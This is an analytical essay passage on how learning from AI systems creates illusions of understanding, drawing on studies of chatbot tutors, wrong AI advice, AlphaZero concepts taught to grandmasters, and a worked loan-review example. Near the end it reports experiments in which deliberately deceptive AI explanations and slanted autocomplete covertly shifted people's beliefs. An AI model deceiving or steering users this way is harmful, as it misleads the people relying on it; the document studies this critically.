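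A system that beats every human player deserves this sort of credit more than most gurus do, because its strength is on record. But a strong system can still produce an idea that is worth little, or an explanation that has little to do with why it wins. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* mentions a similar danger, that people will believe a source has given them a deep explanation when the explanation is quite shallow. Sperber's disciples overrate their master's ideas, but many of them would admit that they don't fully understand him. The loan reviewer instead overrates her own understanding of the system's ideas. The guru effect becomes an illusion of understanding only when people who admire a concept start to feel that they understand it.

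### Illusions in scientific research

People can feel that they understand something when they do not. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argued, partly from Keil's experiments, that scientists may make this mistake too, even though they have more training in explanation than most people.

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, applied the idea to AI in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, which *Nature* published in 2024. They described three illusions:

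- *Explanatory depth*: researchers who rely on AI tools believe that they understand a phenomenon better than they do.
- *Exploratory breadth*: they believe that they are considering every hypothesis worth testing, when they are considering only those that the tools can test.
- *Objectivity*: they believe that the tools have no point of view, or every point of view, when the tools carry those of their makers and their training data.

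Of the illusions Messeri and Crockett describe, only the illusion of explanatory depth is a mistake about how well someone understands something. A researcher could understand her AI tool perfectly and still not notice the questions it had led her to ignore. That failure is more like steering. Their article is an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't show how common any of the illusions is among scientists.

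Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, raises a doubt about the idea of illusory understanding. The world is so complicated that every scientific explanation leaves something out, so if an incomplete explanation were enough for an illusion, all scientists would have one all the time. Heck answers that scientists who treat their explanations as provisional are aware of the limits, so they are not under an illusion. The same reasoning applies to modest learners like Lisa. Heck recommends tools that expose the gaps, such as formal models and preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and method before they collect data.

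### Explanations of an AI system's decisions

The earliest experiments on this illusion with AI concerned explanations of the system itself. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, published by Michael Chromik and colleagues in 2021, reports two studies, one with 40 participants and another with 107 crowd workers. People without technical training tried to understand a model from explanations of its individual predictions. They formed a picture of how the whole model behaved, and their confidence in it fell when the researchers tested them on it. This is close to the original zipper result, though the studies predate the chatbots most people now use.

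*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) examined how such mistakes arise. The researchers interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit, using three common kinds of explanation. Participants mostly read the information in an explanation correctly, but when asked for information it did not contain, they often made up an answer without realising it. For example, one explanation was a curve showing how an applicant's score would change if a single feature of the application changed. Participants took characteristics of the curve as evidence of how important the feature was, which the curve did not show.

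More explanations did not reliably help. Many participants kept their first interpretation even though they also had a dashboard and a chatbot that could supply further explanations. In a second study, with 316 people, a different chatbot worked better. It told users when their question went beyond what an explanation could support, said why, and offered another explanation that did answer it. People became significantly better at recognising inferences that the explanation didn't justify.

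The loan reviewer could make the same mistake about the word "history". The definition doesn't specify whether a firm's history continues when new owners take over, so she fills in whatever seems natural to her and takes it to be part of the definition, not a guess. A longer definition wouldn't correct her if she had no reason to look for the missing part. It would help more if the system told her plainly that the definition doesn't settle the question.

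### Learning something with an assistant

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) report the experiment closest to the reviewer's situation in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They randomly assigned 85 participants, most of them students, to one of four assistants built on the same language model. The standard assistant gave a full answer immediately. The second asked participants to explain the answer back in their own words and then corrected them. The third presented counterarguments and common misconceptions. The fourth gave hints and withheld the solution until participants had made an attempt.

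Participants did two tasks. In one, they talked to the assistant for six to eight minutes about an academic concept, until they felt they understood it. In the other, they had 10 to 15 minutes to solve a puzzle about weighing coins on a balance. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher marked the answers using a scheme fixed in advance.

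People who used the standard assistant rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 on average. But they averaged only 1.90 out of 3 for their answers and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle, the lowest marks of the four groups on both tasks.

The results are less decisive than the paper's title. On the concept task, the differences in marks between the four groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.156), so chance could account for them. The differences on the puzzle were significant, but solving a puzzle isn't the same as learning a concept. The three special assistants also offered quizzes and summaries that the standard one lacked, and wrote shorter replies, so it's hard to say which feature caused the differences. The gap between the rating of 4.65 out of 5 and the marks out of 3 looks large, but its size depends on how the two scales are matched.

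A comparison at the University of Chile had a similar result. According to the newspaper El Día, students either talked to ChatGPT about a set of topics or read texts containing the same information, and two specialists marked their answers out of 4. The chatbot group had a larger gap between confidence and results. It averaged 2.47, compared with 2.75 for the readers, and wrote less, with an average of 43.8 words compared with 59.6.

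The readers' answers stayed closer to the wording of the original texts. They may have learned more, or the specialists may have given marks for remembered phrases, which someone can repeat without understanding them. The newspaper doesn't report the number of students or a significance test, and a difference of 0.28 points is small. The researchers did not conclude that ChatGPT is bad for learning.

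Other comparisons of chatbots with older sources have had mixed results. In *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (2024), 92 students learned from books, the web or ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT made no difference to how well students understood key concepts, but those who used it retained the concepts less well than those who used books. Shiri Melumad, a consumer psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues had more than 10,000 people research topics such as growing vegetables and then write advice for a friend. Science News reported in *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* that people who used a search engine developed deeper knowledge than those who used a chatbot. According to Science News Explores, the chatbot users' knowledge was shallower even when both groups saw identical facts, as they did in some of the seven experiments.

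People with shallow knowledge have an illusion of understanding only if they think they know more than they do. A gardener who reads a chatbot's summary may be aware that she has learned only the outline. To show an illusion, researchers need to ask people to rate their own understanding and also test those same people, which is why the smaller studies from Cyprus and Chile are more relevant here than the much larger one on advice.

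Of these studies, Eleftheriou and colleagues' concept task and the comparison of ChatGPT with books come closest to measuring whether people learned a concept. But a single open-ended question can cover only part of the checklist adapted from Hills. The assistants also taught ideas that humans already had, so a student's illusion of understanding might not last as long as it would with a concept only the system has.

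### Accepting an answer

Several well-known results concern people who wanted an answer from an AI system and were not trying to learn. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, a PsyPost article, describes a study in which people worked on 20 problems with AI assistance. They thought they had got about 17 right, but they had got about 13. Because the AI improved their scores, the 13 correct answers don't show how well they could have done alone.

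Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviewed evidence and argued that using a language model can improve people's output while making them worse at judging their own competence. He also found that it flattens the usual relationship between competence and confidence. People of different ability become more similar in confidence, so an employer would learn less about an employee's ability from how confident she seems.

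*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some people could also ask an AI system. The researchers chose questions and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that would almost always produce a wrong answer, so that sensible reliance on a good tool could not explain the results.

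When people could consult AI, they almost stopped saying that they didn't know. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those with access to it declined 3%. The accuracy and confidence figures usually given with this result come from other parts of the study. Across the groups that had no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when AI was available. The researchers measured confidence in only one experiment, where it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. In that experiment, people declined less often even without AI, and the share of "don't know" responses fell from 17% to 1%.

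A third experiment shows where the extra mistakes came from. Without AI and without payment, participants declined to answer 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. With AI, they declined 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. Of the additional 47 percentage points of wrong answers, 30 correspond to people who would otherwise have admitted ignorance, and 17 to people who would otherwise have been right but accepted the AI's wrong answer.

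| Third experiment, no payment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% |
| Correct | 28% | 11% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% |

Financial incentives helped a little. When people in the same experiment earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less often and got 16% right instead of 11%. They declined 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without AI who faced the same payments. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as summaries now do in search engines, and the share of "don't know" responses among unpaid participants fell from 35% to 1%.

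These experiments measure whether people accept an answer to a factual question, such as the colour of a turtle, which involves no concept to understand. People also usually judge their knowledge of facts fairly well, and the participants without AI did so here. In the experiment that recorded confidence, those without AI or payment got 28% of the questions right, which roughly matched their confidence. With AI, the unpaid group got only 10% right.

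That may not be an illusion of understanding, because the question was "How confident are you about your answer?" Someone who trusts the AI could reply "very" while knowing that she has never noticed the turtle. She would be misjudging the AI, not her own understanding. In the loan reviewer's case, the system's labels were correct, but she misjudged her own part in producing them.

The study's model was unreliable, which also limits how far the findings apply to ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were frequently right on all but the hardest question. The researchers say that nobody has tested whether people become as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the advice is usually correct. People might become more reluctant, because they would have better reason to trust the advice. The reluctance would then usually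 do less harm, but people would get less practice at noticing when the advice is wrong.

Still, the result matters for learning concepts, because a learner has to notice that she doesn't know something before she can try to learn it. When the bakery's application arrived without a label, the loan reviewer couldn't help noticing. If the system had shown a label, right or wrong, she would probably have agreed and gone on to the next file.

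### Teaching that narrows the gap

The gap between felt and actual understanding depends a good deal on how the assistant behaves. In Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment, students who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding at 4.32 out of 5, slightly lower than students with the standard assistant did. But they scored 2.36 out of 3, compared with 1.90 for the standard group. Converted roughly to scales of 0 to 100, the standard group rated its understanding at 91 and scored 63, while the self-explanation group rated its understanding at 83 and scored 79. The gap was 28 points in the standard group and 4 in the self-explanation group, and most of that difference came from better answers. The difference in marks could still be due to chance (p = 0.073 after correction for several comparisons).

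Self-explanation has the same effect as the writing stage in Rozenblit and Keil's experiment, except that the student then gets help with whatever she couldn't explain. One participant said she scrolled back up to check whether she had understood the assistant's answer. The self-explanation group also finished the concept task significantly faster than the standard group.

Hints worked best on the puzzle. Students whose assistant gave hints scored more than one standard deviation higher than those with the standard assistant (p = 0.002), and they did not report a heavier workload. These students hardly ever pressed the buttons for a hint or a solution. The assistant was already breaking the problem into steps and asking for the next one, which seems to have been enough help.

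In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh found that students who filled in blanks in interactive study guides written by ChatGPT were less overconfident than students who reread the text or used guides without blanks. They also did better on test questions that matched the blanks, but overall the AI's study materials did not improve test scores compared with rereading. So a student can become a better judge of what she knows without learning much more.

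These methods have a commercial disadvantage. Eleftheriou and colleagues worry that people will abandon a tool that makes them feel slower or less clever. Participants in their study were allowed to skip some of the exercises, and those who received counterarguments saw an average of about 2.5 quizzes per task and answered about 0.8. People who already feel they understand have little reason to do an exercise that would show them otherwise.

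## What four chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Some of AlphaZero's chess concepts may be new to everyone, unlike the ideas students learned from their assistants. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the program, tried to teach them to four grandmasters, and tested the players on new positions without AlphaZero's help. The 2023 preprint gave the results as percentages. The 2025 journal version adds the number of puzzles each player solved, which makes it easier to judge how strong the evidence is.

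### Finding a concept inside the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win, and the search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. As the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations* (16,384 of them in layer 19). Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score that should be high when the concept is present. Researchers have found many concepts in other networks this way, but the method misses any concept that a network stores in a more complicated form.

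Nobody could label positions with concepts that nobody knew, so the researchers relied on the search. They took the continuation that it rated highest and compared it with one that it rated lower. If the first was better because it increased something, such as the activity of White's pieces, then positions along it should score higher for that something than positions along the second. Finding the weights *v* became an optimisation problem:

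minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t* ≤ *T*

Here *z*⁺ₜ stands for the activations *t* moves into the better continuation, *z*⁻ₜ for those *t* moves into the worse one, and *T* for the number of moves compared. The researchers reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero's play avoided, such as losing a piece. They ignored pairs of continuations with similar ratings, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added worse continuations that branched off later in the line, so that fewer lists of weights would fit by chance.

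The L1 norm, ‖*v*‖₁, is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Minimising it tends to make most of the weights zero. The inequalities as written would allow all of them to be zero, so in practice the better continuation has to score higher by some margin. Suppose the margin is 1, and the better continuation raises one activation by 2 and another by 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0 reach the margin, and so do weights of 0.4 and 0.2. The first pair has the smaller sum (0.5 against 0.6), so minimising the L1 norm selects it and drops the second activation. Minimising the sum of the squared weights would select the second pair (0.20 against 0.25) and keep both activations. Using fewer activations fits Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept, which leaves out irrelevant information.

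### Choosing concepts worth teaching

This procedure can produce a list of weights even when there is nothing interesting to find. Some lists represented familiar chess ideas, and others fitted only a single position. To improve their chances of finding something interesting, the researchers started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, so the disagreements pointed to things AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

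The researchers then checked whether each concept could be taught to another AI. For each concept, they collected *prototypes*, positions in which the weights gave AlphaZero's chosen continuation a higher score than a worse one at every step. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program about the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers trained the student on some of the prototypes to bring its move probabilities closer to AlphaZero's, then measured how often the two agreed on prototypes the student had not seen.

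For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played these positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But training on prototypes also improved students' play in random positions more than training on random positions did. Students must therefore have learned some better chess in general from the prototypes, as well as the concept.

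The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions through the network and found that, in layers 19 and 23, AlphaZero's games produced activations that varied in more independent directions than those from grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857 in layer 19). They extracted the main directions for each set of games and tried to rebuild each concept's weights from them:

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

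They kept a concept only if this number was positive regardless of how many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. The two filters together therefore kept about 17 concepts in every thousand.

A positive score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. A grandmaster may still have had the idea, since players consider many plans they never dare to try. The researchers also used AlphaZero's network to represent both sets of games, and the network may not represent a human idea as a human would.

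### The lessons and the test

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The researchers did not reveal which results belonged to whom.

Each player got a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, the players tried to find the best continuation in four prototype positions for each concept. In the second, they studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved four new puzzles for each concept. According to the preprint, the players worked at home, with two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A player with 12 puzzles per phase therefore had about ten minutes for each in the first and third phases. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random.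 They gave no explanation in words and never told the players which puzzles belonged to the same concept.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| Total (arithmetic) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

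The journal gives the fourth player's final score as 7 out of 15, which would be 47%, but the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it fits 7 out of 16, as does the preprint's 44%.

All four players improved, but each had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so one puzzle changes a score by 8.3 or 6.25 percentage points. The fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before. The first player, who accounted for almost half of the total gain, started at zero and so could not have done worse. Together, the other three went from 13 to 19 correct out of 40.

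Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because by the usual formula, 13 whole-number changes with this average and this mix of rises and falls must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the 7 implied by the reported figures. It would still be unlikely to arise by chance if the 13 concepts were independent, but they may not be, since only four people produced all the scores. A cruder check ignores the size of the changes. If the scores on the ten concepts that changed had each been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof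 of concept and say that statistical conclusions require a larger one.

### What the players may have learned

One grandmaster at first solved none of the four puzzles for a concept, then solved two of four new ones after studying the concept. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which by the usual count trades nine points for six. White still stands better, because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move, preparing to advance and sacrifice a pawn near White's own king. The grandmaster called this pawn advance "not natural".

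It is hard to say what the player learned, because Schut and colleagues aren't sure what the concept is. They describe it as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. A graph relating the concept to human ones linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but those links don't do much to clarify what the concept is.

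The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, and across the whole study, scores did not improve on five concepts. A player may have found such a concept too difficult or may have known it already. The later puzzles may also have been harder than the earlier ones. Four puzzles before and four after are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Still, this was a better test of learning than most of the tests in the chatbot experiments. The players faced new positions and could no longer see AlphaZero's answers, so they could not succeed by remembering a move. Schut and colleagues write in the preprint that a right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong, which reduced the effect of lucky guesses but left some room for the marker's judgment. The players worked at home, but probably none of them consulted a chess engine, because their scores were so low.

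The main weakness is that the grandmasters had no comparison, whereas the AI students were compared with others trained on random positions. No second group of players studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, and nobody received a sham concept made up of unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters might have improved just as much from an hour with any of AlphaZero's games. The AI students' results make this more plausible, since studying a concept's prototypes improved their play even in positions chosen at random.

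Schut and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the lessons may have prompted players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think grandmasters are less susceptible to this than weaker players because grandmasters already look for such moves routinely. That may be true in grandmasters' own games, where most positions have no hidden solution. But the researchers had picked positions in which even two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and by the end of the second phase each player had seen a dozen or more surprising answers. A player who concluded only that the obvious move was probably wrong would have had an advantage in the final test.

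The Lichess blogger had a different doubt, which was that strong players often know an idea and see it on the board, but don't play it because they miss a critical move in the variations. In the puzzle with the bishop, AlphaZero's choice depends on a queen sacrifice several moves later, which a player could overlook without lacking any concept. This is a good explanation for the low scores in the first phase, but a weaker one for the improvement, because an hour of study is unlikely to make a world-class player calculate much better.

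Even if the gain came from the concepts, the test covered only part of what it takes to grasp one. The players had to choose moves, which are among the consequences of a concept. They never had to identify the positions a concept applied to, and they would have had trouble doing so, since they didn't know which puzzles went together. Kim and colleagues later suggested testing this by having a learner study a superhuman chess concept and then predict, for each new position, whether the machine would detect the concept in it. The grandmasters also never had to reject a misapplied concept.

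The grandmasters' praise for AlphaZero's ideas, which they called "clever" and "very nice", can't fill these gaps, because a player can admire a queen sacrifice after seeing it without being able to find the next one. If anything, the comments show that the players were modest about their understanding. One described the positions as "very complicated". Schut and colleagues asked them to summarise their thinking freely, and free comments can't be compared with test scores as numerical ratings can. The study therefore doesn't measure whether the players overestimated what they had learned.

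The four grandmasters' scores make it plausible that machine-specific concepts can be transferred to humans, but don't establish it. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with a control group or more players. Some later work nevertheless mentions the result without its qualifications. For instance, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) lists "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans" among what earlier research has identified.

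### Why chess limits the danger of steering

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so a higher score means only that players agreed with the program more often. If the concepts caused this, they steered the players, who now chose different moves in the same kinds of position. A bank could report the same result about its loan reviewers, because their agreement with its system would rise whether or not the system's labels were any good.

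In chess, other people can check whether the new moves are better by playing the position out from both sides or analysing it with Stockfish, a strong engine that other programmers developed. The Lichess blogger did some of this checking for the bishop puzzle by comparing the same continuation with Black's pawn on h6 and on its original square. White had the advantage with the pawn on h6, and Black was much better with it on its original square. The comparison didn't require any knowledge of AlphaZero's concept. A player who adopted a bad idea from the program would also start losing games, and her Elo rating would fall within months.

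This protection has limits. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero's training rewarded the best possible play, whereas people also win by exploiting an opponent's weaknesses or shortage of time. A queen sacrifice that is correct for AlphaZero may be a mistake for a grandmaster who can't find the precise moves that must follow, but Stockfish would still rate it as a good move. The player would have to look at her own results to find out whether the concept works for her.

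### Whether player and program have the same concept

A grandmaster who now finds AlphaZero's moves may have learned AlphaZero's concept, or a human idea that happens to lead to the same moves. Putnam described a similar case, in which two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, were taken for a single kind, jade. The concept and the human idea could lead to different moves in other positions.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human concepts can be read out of AlphaZero's network, even though the network was trained without human games.

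In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result for a different program, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested whether they could detect six human concepts in its activations, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). One of their methods used sparse weights like those of Schut and colleagues. Their best results reached about 85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18.

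They also tried positions from Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces so that memorised openings are useless. When they trained their detectors on standard chess and tested them on Chess960, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4% with the sparse weights. They concluded that the network relies on memorised patterns, and summarised the fall across all methods as 10–20%. With the sparse weights, however, accuracy fell by less than nine percentage points for four of the six concepts.

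Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as increasingly "alien". This matters for the grandmasters because Schut and colleagues also looked for their concepts in late layers, where the match with human ideas may be weakest. But the match could weaken because the last layers have to produce a move, and by then the network may no longer need to represent who controls the centre. Low accuracy shows that a particular method couldn't find a human concept in those layers, not that an alien one has replaced it. Lomasov and colleagues also studied a network other than AlphaZero.

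Neither study included human learners, so neither shows what the four grandmasters were thinking when they found the right moves. One way to investigate would be to have players put a concept into words and test whether the description holds in new positions. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) introduces a similar measure for explanations written by language models, scoring each explanation by how well its ideas generalise to other positions. Leading models did surprisingly badly, often describing superficial features of the board. Their average score nearly tripled when they used a method resembling the first step of the AlphaZero study, looking for properties that appear after one move but not after the alternative. If the measure also works for explanations that people write, it could show whether a grandmaster's account of an idea applies beyond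 the puzzles that inspired it.

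## How the choice of a concept changes a judgment

A concept learned from an AI system can change a loan reviewer's decisions even if the system has said nothing false. The concept may group together firms she would otherwise have judged separately, or lead her to pay more attention to some features of a firm and less to others. Its name may make the firms it covers sound good or bad, and it may make some questions easier to ask than others. If the concept is bad, she may get no warning for years, unlike a chess player with a bad idea.

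### Grouping cases that differ

Suppose the bank has records of 100 loans to small firms. Sixty of the firms had steady income, and 3 of those (5%) defaulted. The other 40 had falling income, and 10 of those (25%) defaulted. The reviewer approves any class of firms with a default rate below 10%, so if the next 100 applicants resemble these, she will approve the 60 with steady income.

The system then teaches her "recoverable strain", which covers 20 of the 40 firms with falling income. Three of these 20 defaulted (15%), compared with 7 of the other 20 (35%). The name is fair, since 17 of the 20 firms it covers repaid. But the concept doesn't yet change any of her decisions, because 15% is above her limit.

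Her decisions change when the system reports its results for "sound or recoverable" firms, a class that combines the 60 steady firms with the 20 under recoverable strain. Six of these 80 firms (7.5%) defaulted, so she approves all 80, even though the 20 strained firms are no safer than before.

| How the system divides the 100 firms | Default rate of each class | Firms approved | Defaults among them |
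|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| Steady income; falling income | 5%; 25% | 60 | 3 |
| Steady income; recoverable strain; other falling income | 5%; 15%; 35% | 60 | 3 |
| Sound or recoverable; other falling income | 7.5%; 35% | 80 | 6 |

Every figure in the table is true, and the reviewer follows the same rule throughout. She also fully understands the new class. She can say which firms belong to it and why, she knows its default rate, and she would notice if the system included a two-year-old firm with falling income. But the steady firms' low default rate offsets the higher rate of the others, and she has learned nothing that would help her notice this. The bank could add almost 60 firms that default at 15% to the 60 steady ones before the average reached 10%.

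Whether this harms the bank depends on what the limit is for. Suppose 10% is the point at which lending breaks even, so that each default costs nine times what the bank earns on a repaid loan. If the profit on one repaid loan is 1, the original 60 loans earn 57 and lose 27, a profit of 30. The 80 loans earn 74 and lose 54, a profit of 20. Approving a third more firms has cut the bank's profit by a third. But if the bank wants to lend as much as possible while keeping its overall default rate below 10%, the 80 loans are the better choice, since their default rate is 7.5%. The reviewer may never have asked which of these aims her rule served, because under the old division she would have approved the same 60 firms for either one.

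Philosophers of probability call the underlying difficulty the *reference class problem*. An old firm with falling income belongs to classes with default rates of 13%, 25%, 15% and 7.5%. The records alone don't determine which rate the reviewer should use.

### Directing attention

To apply "recoverable strain", the reviewer has to look up a firm's income and how long it has been trading, but not its debts or whether it depends on a single customer. Before she learned the concept, she might have read the bakery's file and wondered why the new owners had given up baking. Now she may just look for the year the bakery opened. Learning the concept can change her decision even if the bank publishes no default rates, because she knows different things about the firm when she decides.

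A concept is useful largely because it leaves things out, but the system may have left out something relevant. If the bank's old records rarely included a change of owner, the system had little chance to learn that it mattered.

### Praise and blame in a name

The reviewer's colleagues might have called the same 20 firms "declining veterans" or "firms three times as likely to default as steady ones". Both descriptions are as true as "recoverable strain", but a reviewer who learned either would probably feel less inclined to lend.

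In a 1938 essay, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a way of arguing that he called *persuasive definition*. He distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, which determines what it applies to, from its emotive meaning, the approval or disapproval it expresses. A persuasive definition changes the word's descriptive meaning but keeps its emotive meaning. According to Stevenson, quoted in ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, the purpose is "a redirection of people's attitudes", which the speaker may pursue without realising it.

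In Stevenson's example, two people discuss a friend who has had little education and makes rather obvious literary references. One concludes that the friend lacks culture. The other accepts these facts but replies that culture, in the true sense, means imagination and originality, which the friend has. The second speaker applies the word "culture" to imagination instead of education and expects people's admiration for culture to carry over, without giving any reason to value imagination more.

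Stevenson observed that such definitions usually make a vague word more precise, so they look like improvements. "Sound" is vague praise for a firm. If the system defined a sound firm as one with steady income or a long trading history, the reviewer would have a clearer rule, but 20 firms with falling income would be praised as sound.

Some concepts, such as cruelty and courage, both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call these *thick concepts*. Someone who calls a remark cruel describes it and also condemns it. Philosophers disagree about whether the description can be separated from the evaluation. Some think a person could learn to identify cruel acts without sharing or even imagining the disapproval, while others think she would misjudge unfamiliar cases.

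"Recoverable strain" is easier to replace with a neutral name than "cruelty" is. A clerk can apply it from a firm's accounts and trading history, whatever she thinks of such firms, so the bank could rename it "class B" and sort firms exactly as before. The new name would remove the encouragement but not the effect of the grouping, since a "class A" that combined the steady firms with class B would still have a default rate of 7.5%. Coining new words for machine concepts, as Hewitt and colleagues propose, would likewise avoid loaded names without changing the effect of the grouping.

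### Questions that become hard to ask

Once the bank's forms have a box for "sound or recoverable", a manager can find out in seconds how many such firms the bank lent to last year and how many defaulted. But if the forms no longer record whether a firm's income was falling, he has to go back to the original accounts to find out how many of the firms with falling income in that class defaulted. Their 15% default rate is then hard to discover even for someone who suspects a problem.

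This effect can outlast the others. A reviewer who learns about the averaging can correct for it the same day, and she can learn to ignore an encouraging name. But if the bank has kept only the new labels for five years, nobody can easily reconstruct the old division for that period. Any system the bank later trains on those records will also start from the new division.

### Experiments on opinions and arguments

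The experiments closest to this kind of steering varied the opinions, arguments or labels people encountered. None isolated the effect of supplying a new concept.

In an early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions for continuing their sentences from the language model GPT-3, set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

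Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant's slant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. The researchers couldn't say how the assistant had changed people's minds. It might have given them arguments they hadn't thought of, or they might have inferred their own opinion from what they found themselves writing.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, with 2,582 participants in all, that tried to separate these explanations. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with an AI assistant that favoured it. Another group instead read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The assistant moved people's attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point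 scale, more than the list did, so new arguments can't be the whole explanation.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. In the earlier study, people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with them. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably liked standardised testing less than average to begin with, which would make the shift in their views more striking.

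In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about one of four subjects, such as the death penalty or fracking. They warned some participants beforehand that the suggestions were biased and told others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinions. A bank that only warned its reviewer that her system's concepts might be slanted would therefore have little reason to expect the warning to help much, although the experiment tested slanted opinions rather than slanted groupings.

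Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied how an AI's verdicts and explanations affect people's judgments in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Their 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's feedback on each and could then change their rating. Half rated news headlines and half rated trivia. Some received only a verdict of true or false, and others also received an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

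A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72. The paper's example of a deceptive explanation is the statement that an aeroplane's black box is bright orange, which is true, so at least one trivia item seems to have been mislabelled. This mistake doesn't affect the figures above, which come from the headlines.

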